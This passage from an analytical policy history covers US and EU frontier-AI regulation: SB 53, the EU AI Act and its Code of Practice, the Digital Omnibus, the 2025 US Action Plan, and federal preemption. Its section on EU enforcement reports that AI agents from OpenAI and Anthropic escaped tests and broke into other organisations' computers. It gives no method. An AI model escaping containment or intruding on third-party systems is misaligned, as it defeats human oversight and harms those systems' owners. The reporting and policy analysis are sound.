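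The reactions to SB 53 show which of the earlier objections had mattered most, because the bill left out SB 1047's provisions on perjury, audits and shutdown, as well as those that opponents had seen as a threat to open models. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, but it welcomed the law after he signed it. Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction. Ball, who had tried to stop SB 1047, praised the drafters of SB 53 for their restraint.

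Chamber of Progress still objected, arguing that the law would discourage people from founding AI companies in California. That objection is hard to reconcile with the revenue threshold, since a new company would need $500 million in annual revenue before the main duties applied. a16z's Collin McCune credited the drafters with considering start-ups but objected that the state was still regulating how companies develop AI. By 2026, he and Matt Perault were objecting even to published safety plans.

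In June 2025, before Hochul's changes, Midha attacked the RAISE Act as another bad state law that would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. He was no longer complaining about science fiction. Thierer and David Sacks wanted the federal government to set the rules, so California could not have met their objection by narrowing the bill further.

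## Pressure to weaken or delay the EU rules on general-purpose AI

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, four weeks before California's legislature passed SB 1047. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based (text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Congress can override a California law but not a European one, so American opponents had to pressure Brussels instead.

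In the AI Act, "high-risk" systems are AI products for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The rules for these systems mostly protect the people a bad system would harm, such as job applicants, borrowers and patients. The duties that deal with weapons and loss of control are in a separate chapter on general-purpose models. A politician can therefore ask to delay the high-risk rules without taking a position on catastrophic risk.

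### What the Act and the Code require

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties but not from the copyright policy, and they lose this exemption if their model poses a "systemic risk".

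The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread widely and significantly affect the EU market. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The term is broader than catastrophic risk, because a model that damaged elections without killing anyone could qualify.

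A model falls into this class by default if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and SB 1047. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, its developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. This addresses the objection that the American proposals would miss dangerous models whose training fell below the threshold.

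Developers of models with systemic risk have five extra duties:

- notify the Commission;
- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its flaws;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware from attackers.

None of this amounts to licensing.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains how to carry out these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but under Article 55 of the Act, a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model.

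Under the safety chapter, a developer identifies the risks of its model, estimates their likelihood and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process until they are. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers must always assess. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes them broadly as follows:

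- **CBRN:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes the attack much worse;
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure;
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

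Developers must also look for other systemic risks. The Dutch civil-society organisation ALLAI (2025) gives major accidents and harm to democratic processes as examples. ASIS International reports that the Commission, when presenting the Code, named chemical and biological weapons and loss of control among the dangers that the Act requires developers to address. Opponents of the Code therefore faced a regulator that had made loss of control an official concern.

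### Three governments ask for self-regulation

The AI Act nearly became law without its duties on general-purpose models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for these models, which negotiators then called foundation models. The three countries proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards describing what a model can do and where it fails, and authorities would impose no penalties at first.

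The three governments argued that the risks lie in the applications of AI and not in the technology itself. Andrew Ng later made the same argument against SB 1047. In both cases, the argument has the weakness that rules for applications would not constrain terrorists.

The governments also had companies to protect, since France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha hoped to compete with the American labs. This helps explain why governments that had accepted detailed rules for recruitment software objected to rules for the models underlying it, though it does not make their argument wrong.

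In December 2023, negotiators reached a compromise that kept legal duties for all general-purpose models and reserved the heaviest for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. It left the details to codes of practice, which the three governments had wanted, but backed these codes with a statute and fines.

### Vance in Paris

The next major challenge came from US Vice President JD Vance, who spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The summit was the third in a series that Britain had started in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vance said, adding that his subject was opportunity. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

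Vance criticised two European laws by name: the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which covers personal data. He also made the regulatory-capture argument against large companies that ask for safety rules.

Vance allowed that some safety concerns were legitimate, and he did not call catastrophic risk imaginary. He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse by hostile governments. The speech is good evidence of the new administration's priorities and its dislike of European regulation in general, but much weaker evidence of what Vance thought about the dangers that the Code's safety chapter covers, because he did not discuss them one by one.

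Bloomberg reported that in April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code. The drafters had published their third draft in March, and they finished the Code in July, so any concession to the letter should appear as a difference between those two texts.

### What changed between the drafts

| | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
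|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Always assess | Always assess | Always assess |
| AI that automates AI research | Always assess | No longer a separate risk | A possible cause of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Always assess | On a list for potential consideration | Consider with other risks to fundamental rights |
| Copyright checks on data sets from other companies | Included | Included | Dropped |

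Every draft included the dangers at the centre of the catastrophic-risk debate. The drafters dropped a copyright measure after March but kept all four risks that developers must always assess. The American letter therefore had little effect on safety, at least in the text of the rules.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presented its changes as refinements that kept the Code's objectives, but it reduced the Code's requirements by moving discrimination off the compulsory list of risks. The final text partly reversed this. ALLAI explains that developers must now list possible systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and the welfare of society, and then pay particular attention to four specified risks.

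Lobbying may explain some of these changes. In an April 2025 report, the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had separate workshops with the people drafting the Code, while most other participants had far fewer chances to make their case. This access gave the companies a chance to influence the text, but it does not prove that they did. Experts outside the companies had also argued for a shorter list of risks that developers could measure.

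The companies did not get everything they wanted. In March 2025, the European branch of the technology association CCIA objected to copyright and transparency duties that it said would threaten trade secrets, and to outside assessments that it considered burdensome. Only the objection to outside assessments concerned the duties on catastrophic risk, and the companies mostly lost on that point. The final Code still requires independent evaluators unless the developer's model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the developer has searched and cannot find anyone qualified.

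The leading labs may have objected less to the list of risks because they already tested their models for many of them. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had policies covering biological weapons and cyberattacks. A duty to assess those risks added little to their work, whereas a copyright rule could affect the data used to train every one of their models.

### Stop the clock

On 3 July 2025, a week before the final Code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. Under this delay, developers would have had no legal duty to assess catastrophic risks until August 2027.

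The companies argued that the rules were unclear, overlapped and hurt competitiveness, but did not claim that the dangers were unreal. Most of these companies buy AI models or build products on them. The high-risk rules were probably the greater burden for a carmaker, and the safety chapter did not apply to it.

They had a fair complaint about timing. The Act had called for codes of practice by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published this one only 23 days before the duties began on 2 August. The Commission still refused to wait, and its spokesman said there would be no grace period. That was only partly accurate, because although the duties started on time, the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaching them until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models already on the market before August 2025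 had until August 2027 to comply.

In September 2025, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause to the high-risk stage of the AI Act until its drawbacks were clearer. He said that the codes of practice had helped clarify companies' responsibilities. Some headlines described his proposal as a call to pause the AI Act, but it would have left the duties on catastrophic risk as they were.

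### Meta refuses and xAI signs one chapter

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the whole Code. Mistral had asked for the two-year delay only weeks earlier, so its signature is poor evidence that it welcomed the rules. Google signed while warning that departures from European copyright law, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

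Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on 18 July that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also said he shared the concerns in the European companies' letter.

Kaplan was right that the Code goes beyond the Act in at least one respect. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate their models and run adversarial tests on them, but only the Code requires them to hire outsiders to do so. A company could therefore accept the Act's duty to test for catastrophic risks and still object to hiring outside testers. Kaplan did not say whether this was Meta's position.

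Meta still had to comply with the Act after refusing to sign the code of practice. It had given up only the Commission's recommended way of showing compliance. Llama 3.1 405B was above the Act's compute threshold, so the open-source exemption did not cover it.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed the safety and security chapter alone on 31 July. It said that it supported AI safety, but it called the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation". No other large developer separated the two so clearly. Its choice fits Musk's support for SB 1047 a year earlier, although xAI also had an obvious commercial reason to avoid promises about copyright. It must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means.

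### What the Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. The proposal would have delayed the high-risk rules for a period that depended on when technical standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The final version, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, set fixed dates instead and entered into force on 27 July 2026.

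The high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment and credit will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts will apply from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. The legislators' stated reason was that neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready.

The Omnibus gave developers of general-purpose models no such delay. It amends Articles 50 and 56 but not Articles 51 to 55, which contain the compute threshold and the developers' duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, also confirms that these duties continue to apply.

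The Omnibus did make smaller changes that affect the models and their developers. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Developers can still rely on a code judged adequate, but the legislators stressed that signing one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Developers also gained limited permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when they need it to find and correct bias.

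Other changes made the law stricter. The Commission's AI Office became the only supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and it may inspect the maker's premises in the EU. The regulation grants these powers over AI systems, although *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes them as new powers over model developers. The Commission's powers over the models themselves come from the original Act. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

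| Who | What they wanted | Effect on catastrophic-risk duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and Italy, 2023 | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first | No binding duties | Codes backed by law and fines |
| US government, 2025 | Rejection of the draft Code | No agreed way to carry them out | The Commission published the Code |
| European companies, 2025 | A two-year delay for models and high-risk uses | A start in August 2027 | A 12- to 16-month delay for high-risk uses only |
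| Draghi, 2025 | A pause for high-risk uses | None | The same delay |
| Meta, 2025 | No part of the Code | The Act's duties remain | Meta must show compliance another way |
| xAI, 2025 | Only the safety chapter | xAI accepts them | xAI must show compliance another way on copyright and transparency |

Opponents mostly failed to weaken or delay the rules on general-purpose AI models, but those who focused on the rules for high-risk uses got much of what they asked for.

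### Enforcement up to December 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission's new enforcement team had 38 members. A report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus promises the office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

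The Commission sent its first formal questions in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. The Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A good part of the first enforcement effort therefore concerned copyright and paperwork, the subjects of many complaints in 2025.

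Loss of control soon became the more urgent subject. During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

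Constantin adds that some lawyers doubt the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption makes sense for harmless laboratory experiments, but it would be a strange reason to ignore a test that damaged somebody else's computers. The Commission can answer that Article 55 also covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development. The Code goes further, calling for risk assessments before decisions such as starting a large training run. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so a court may have to decide whether the Act applies, especially if the model was not yet on sale.

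On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report incidents does little good when the company has not noticed them.

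Constantin wrote in October that the Commission was investigating the two labs, but in November Virkkunen still described a formal investigation as a possible next step. Later that month, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders, asking them to do more than ask questions. They called for evaluations, removal of models from the market and fines if necessary (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also wanted the EU to check companies' claims about training compute and test results itself, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare.

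Ministers discussed AI safety in Brussels on 1 December. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said Europe should play an important part in shaping safety frameworks, while her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, said Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Neither remark shows whether their governments now support the binding duties that France and Germany resisted in 2023.

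## The 2025 US AI Action Plan: deregulation with national-security evaluation

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, 13 days after the European Commission released the Code of Practice. Both documents cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. European law requires developers to assess those dangers themselves, whereas the White House wanted a government office to assess them with any developers that volunteered.

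### The January order

President Trump ordered the plan on 23 January, three days after he revoked Biden's order. His order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers, including David Sacks, 180 days to write a plan for achieving this. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed the new policy.

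The January order does not mention catastrophic risk, and it uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order. This left the future of the AI Safety Institute uncertain. The Biden administration had created the institute in 2023 without a statute, so the new administration could close it without Congress. But national security was one of the order's three stated aims, and officials could use it to justify testing models for dangerous abilities.

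On 6 February, the White House science office asked the public what the plan should contain. NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, reports 10,068 of them in *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*.

### Who asked for federal tests

None of the best-known light-touch groups appears to have asked the government to test models for CBRN or hacking abilities. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), which summarised the firm's submission, did not mention such tests. Adam Thierer's submission for the R Street Institute did not request them, and neither did a second R Street submission, on cybersecurity, by Brandon Pugh and Haiman Wong (R Street Institute, 2025). The Abundance Institute's *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilson and Smith,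 2025) did not request them either.

By contrast, the Institute for Progress (IFP) wanted the government to build the capacity to evaluate American and foreign models for capabilities that mattered to national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, named biology and cyberattacks as the most plausible catastrophic risks.

| Submission | Federal tests for CBRN or hacking abilities | What it wanted for AI models |
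|---|---|---|
| a16z | None in its summary | Laws against harmful uses; a national institute to give start-ups computing power, data and evaluation tools |
| Thierer | Not requested | Voluntary standards from NIST; Congress to lead on safety |
| Pugh and Wong | Not requested | Voluntary guidelines for open models, which could include pre-release testing |
| Chilson and Smith | Not requested | A renamed AI Safety Institute inside NIST; less liability for model developers |
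| IFP | Requested | Government capacity to evaluate American and foreign models |

a16z compared AI to computers. No law dictates how to build a computer, the firm argued, but the law does punish people who use one to hurt someone. It wanted the government to enforce existing laws and fill any gaps, and not to burden developers because of "speculative fear". Its later *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* includes protection against "catastrophic cyber and national security risks" among nine goals, a subject missing from the 2025 summary.

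Chilson and Smith wrote that models pose no inherent risk to consumers until someone applies them to a purpose. They also proposed that officials ask whether an AI regulation significantly reduces "empirical and significant risks". A federal test for weapons-related abilities would be an obvious way to check whether there is empirical evidence of one such risk, so by their own standard they had a reason to support testing.

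Pugh and Wong accepted that misuse was already happening. They reported that criminals and hacking groups from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used generative AI to translate technical papers and help write code. They wanted officials to focus on threats like these instead of "exaggerated fears". They proposed pre-release tests as part of a voluntary checklist for developers, as an alternative to licensing or certification.

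### What the plan told agencies to do

The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), the plan's official title, came out one day after the 180 days ended. Its main staff drafter was Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*. The law firm McDermott's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* described its contents as "nonbinding policy goals". It consists mostly of recommendations to federal agencies, which take effect only when an agency acts on them. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), from an online archive of AI policy, reproduces the recommendations. These bear most directly on catastrophic risk and state regulation:

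| Subject | Form of the measure | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules | Review and repeal | Federal agencies |
| State AI laws | Condition on discretionary funding | Agencies that award the money |
| Tests of frontier models | Voluntary partnership | CAISI and willing developers |
| Screening of DNA orders | Condition on research funding, with enforcement | Institutions that receive the money |
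| Interpretability and control | Government research, with no budget stated | The defence research agency DARPA, CAISI and the National Science Foundation |

The plan began with deregulation. The White House told agencies to find and remove rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. It also called for a review of all investigations the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, had begun under Biden, to make sure that none relied on theories of liability that unduly burdened AI.

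The plan told agencies with discretionary funding for AI projects to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit its funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. Chilson and Smith had asked for something stronger, guidance on when a state's AI rules would make it ineligible for federal programmes, including those for chip factories and broadband. The plan also told the federal government not to interfere with "prudent" state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation. A state could therefore keep its AI law if it was willing to risk losing the money, but nobody had defined "prudent", so a legislature could not know in advance which laws would cost it funding.

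The plan warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national-security risks, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. It recommended that CAISI evaluate models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with agencies that had relevant expertise. The White House wrote this nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so Mythos cannot explain why the administration began to take AI-assisted hacking seriously.

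The plan's strictest measure against catastrophe applied to biology. Some companies make DNA to order from a sequence that a customer sends. Someone who has learned from an AI model how to build a virus may still need to buy its DNA, so a supplier that checks both the sequence and the customer can stop the attack. The White House wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to use only suppliers and DNA-making equipment with robust checks, and to enforce this rather than rely on the institutions' promises. It also proposed that suppliers share data so that a suspicious customer could not simply try another company.

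The requirement applies only to recipients of federal grants, so a terrorist could still buy from a company that does no screening. However, research laboratories are important customers, and a supplier that wanted their business would have to screen orders. This kind of measure suits the light-touch position because it does not regulate AI developers. In 2023, Thierer had already seen some merit in restricting access to dangerous materials.

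The administration admitted that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood" and that even experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within limits), and robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail.

Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI was safe partly because people build, own and control it. In the 2025 plan, the White House accepted that developers cannot reliably predict how their models will behave, which is one of the main premises of the argument that humans could lose control of AI. But it presented this unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, not as a reason to fear losing control.

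The plan's passage on testing frontier models also left loss of control out of the dangers it named. Biden's order had listed weapons, hacking and evading human control, and the plan kept only the first two.

### From safety institute to CAISI

In June 2025, before the plan appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the House Science Committee (2026). Chilson and Smith had suggested the name "AI Standards Institute" in March. They wanted to depoliticise the office because they thought a standards body loses credibility when it makes controversial decisions that belong to elected officials.

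The Commerce Department had announced the institute in 2023 to lead its work on AI safety. Lutnick gave CAISI narrower tasks: serving as the industry's main government contact for AI testing and research, evaluating models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and leading evaluations of American and adversaries' systems. The office therefore continued to work on dangerous abilities, though officials now described this work as national security.

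Pugh and Wong had made a similar distinction in their submission. They thought people had often used "safety" to justify overly cautious policies, but that "security" made AI more reliable and harder to exploit, and so helped America lead. An opponent of the old institute could support CAISI on those grounds.

The plan gave CAISI a role in more than a dozen recommendations, from standards for secure data centres to intelligence on foreign AI projects. But it did not give the office a statutory basis, so a commerce secretary could again rename it and change its tasks, as happened in June 2025. Congress later took up the issue.

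Some of CAISI's new work was political. In 2024, Thierer and Chilson had feared that officials would use safety tests to put pressure on what models were allowed to say. The White House told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points or censored their answers. It also proposed that the government buy large language models from American companies only if they kept the models "objective" and free from "top-down ideological bias". It did not propose making federal contracts conditional on letting CAISI test models for weapons risks, such as whether they could help make a nerve agent.

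### China as a reason for both policies

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful open model. Trump called it a "wakeup call" for American industry, a phrase that Thierer repeated in his submission. Concern about China appeared in nearly all the submissions that Just Security reviewed, and OpenAI also cited DeepSeek. When the plan came out, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) described the plan's focus as American supremacy in the race with China.

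The argument for deregulation is that the country with the best AI gains military and economic power, and China is close behind, so rules that slow American developers are dangerous. Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) called permissionless AI development "key" to America's economy and security.

The same rivalry also gives the government two reasons to test models. The White House reasoned that because America leads in AI, adversaries will probably soon have models with the same dangers as its own. Testing an American model for hacking ability therefore helps the country prepare for a foreign attack. The government also needs to examine Chinese models because American companies might use them in power grids or other infrastructure. The plan told CAISI to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and other malicious behaviour.

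On this reasoning, testing is a form of intelligence work that the government can do without slowing anyone down. This explains how the same people could support both deregulation and testing without changing their beliefs about catastrophic risk.

DeepSeek is weaker evidence for deregulation than its supporters suggested. a16z cited R1 as proof that failing to prioritise competitiveness could let other countries catch up. But when DeepSeek released the model, American developers faced few rules aimed at frontier AI, so such rules could hardly have held them back. Biden's order had required reports, not permission, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. a16z could reply that it was worried about future rules. That worry had some basis, since Chilson and Smith counted more than 700 AI bills in state legislatures by the end of February 2025 and expected over 1,000 by the end of the sessions.

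Competition with China can also justify more government intervention. Thierer concluded from R1 that export controls could not stop Chinese progress, and he asked the administration to cut back the broad controls that Biden had announced in his last days in office. The White House instead proposed new controls on parts for chip-making machines, and wanted to explore using location-checking features in chips to detect whether the chips had reached countries of concern.

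Pugh and Wong were also willing to consider restrictions on foreign models. They pointed out that DeepSeek had leaked users' chat histories and that people could easily get R1 to ignore its safeguards. But they preferred secure use to blanket bans, and praised Microsoft for running R1 on isolated servers where researchers could experiment without exposing sensitive data. They were mostly concerned about spying and cyberattacks.

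The competition argument is much weaker for loss of control. If a system stops obeying its operators, it may not matter much which country built it, and a race leaves less time to find the fault. Someone who takes that danger seriously could still want America to lead, hoping that American developers would be more careful or would use their lead to solve the problem. But that hope depends on those developers slowing down at some point, and the plan did not specify when they should.

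### Reactions to the testing provisions

The American Presidency Project collected reactions from businesses, some of which praised faster construction of data centres and the removal of obstacles. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, liked the plan's focus on AI's benefits. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* went further, explicitly approving of the government's role in evaluating frontier models for national-security risks.

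This approval is only weak evidence that R Street had changed its position, because Thierer's main complaint in 2024 had been about compulsory reporting, and the new tests were voluntary. R Street's cybersecurity researchers had also been more open to testing than he was.

People who worried more about AI risk also liked parts of the plan. Bullock (2025) listed the section on evaluating frontier models first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, published by the Institute for Law & AI. He cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank that studies AI security, welcomed the plan's proposals on secure military systems and on responding to AI incidents.

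The testing proposal was weak because developers could refuse to take part. Careful companies had good reason to volunteer, since government specialists might spot a danger that their own staff had missed, but there was less reason for careless companies to do so, although their models probably needed testing more. The plan also gave CAISI no power to delay a model's release, even if it found that the model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent.

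Voluntary tests had a practical advantage because CAISI could start them without waiting for Congress. They could also produce the evidence that light-touch advocates had demanded before they would accept a rule. The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes that CAISI cannot issue regulations, but that its findings could lead to them. The White House suggested that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. Opponents of Biden's order had feared that reports would lead to regulation in much the same way.

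## The campaign for federal preemption and what it offered in return

Under the Action Plan, the federal government could threaten to withhold money from a state over its AI law, but only Congress or a court could cancel the law. From the spring of 2025, opponents of state regulation tried to get Congress to cancel such laws. Their first proposal contained no federal safety rules. By July 2026, a Republican who had supported that proposal was sponsoring a bill that would let the government stop a company from developing a dangerous model.

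### A moratorium with nothing behind it

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a 2025 budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported the moratorium. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes it as overriding every state law aimed specifically at AI and replacing those laws with "essentially nothing". On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Even Ted Cruz, its main backer in the Senate, voted to remove it once it had clearly lost, so the margin overstates the opposition.

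Adam Thierer summed up the problem: "you can't preempt something with nothing". A senator who votes to cancel a state's rules on chatbots for children, with no federal rule to replace them, will be blamed if a chatbot then harms a child and will have no defence. Outside the budget process, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a preemption bill needs Democratic votes. But every federal duty that wins over a Democrat makes the bill less attractive to the companies and Republicans who wanted fewer rules.

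This also makes support for such a bill hard to interpret. Someone may accept safety audits in exchange for getting rid of fifty sets of state rules, without believing that the audits will prevent anything.

### The executive order and the White House framework

Late in 2025, Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December for lack of support. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge those laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

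Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He was right, because an executive order directs federal officials. Those officials can sue a state, but a judge still has to find that the state's law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The argument has a similar weakness to the moratorium, because Congress has passed no general AI law for Colorado's to conflict with. The commission would have to rely on older consumer-protection law.

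The administration could still put pressure on states without winning in court. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The original act had plenty of other critics, so the lawsuits may not be why it was replaced. In Utah, a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the state senate's majority leader in a February letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it failed in the Senate. The letter is clearer evidence of the administration's position than the Colorado lawsuits, because the bill would have required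 little more than disclosure from the richest companies.

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, welcomed the framework's urgency but warned that overly restrictive rules might lead to legal challenges. The privacy group EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

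Bullock writes that the administration spent months dismissing national-security risks from AI and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state laws. That is a little harsh, because the Action Plan had already directed CAISI to test models for hacking and weapons abilities. But those tests were voluntary, so a state legislator could hardly treat them as a replacement for a binding law.

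### What a16z put on the table

In its roadmap for federal legislation, a16z tried to offer something in return for federal preemption. The roadmap's nine points include worker training, energy and government services as well as regulation. Much of what a16z wanted from regulators had already appeared in its 2025 submission to the White House. It also proposed protections for children, such as parental controls and a ban on use by under-13s without a parent's consent.

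For "catastrophic cyber and national security risks", a16z suggested that Congress could direct a technical federal office to "identify, test, and benchmark" what models can do, such as helping with a CBRN attack or "the ability to evade human control". Independent experts would help design the assessments, and policy would then follow the evidence.

The second example is a notable change for a16z, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen in 2023 called the idea of AI deciding to kill people a category error. The Action Plan did not include loss of control among the dangers CAISI should test for, and neither did a16z's own 2025 summary. The roadmap does not claim that any model can escape its operators, and a firm that expected the tests to find nothing could also propose them. But a benchmark would be pointless if loss of control could not happen, so a16z had at least come to treat it as a factual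 question.

The roadmap is less convincing on cyberattacks. a16z accepted that AI could let many more people attack critical infrastructure, including people with little technical skill, but argued that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" because it helps defenders as much as attackers. The two sides may not benefit equally. A hospital that takes six months to install a software fix gains little from a model that finds the flaw on the first day, while an attacker can use the discovery at once. The argument also does not apply to biology, because a model that helps someone make a virus does not give everyone else a vaccine.

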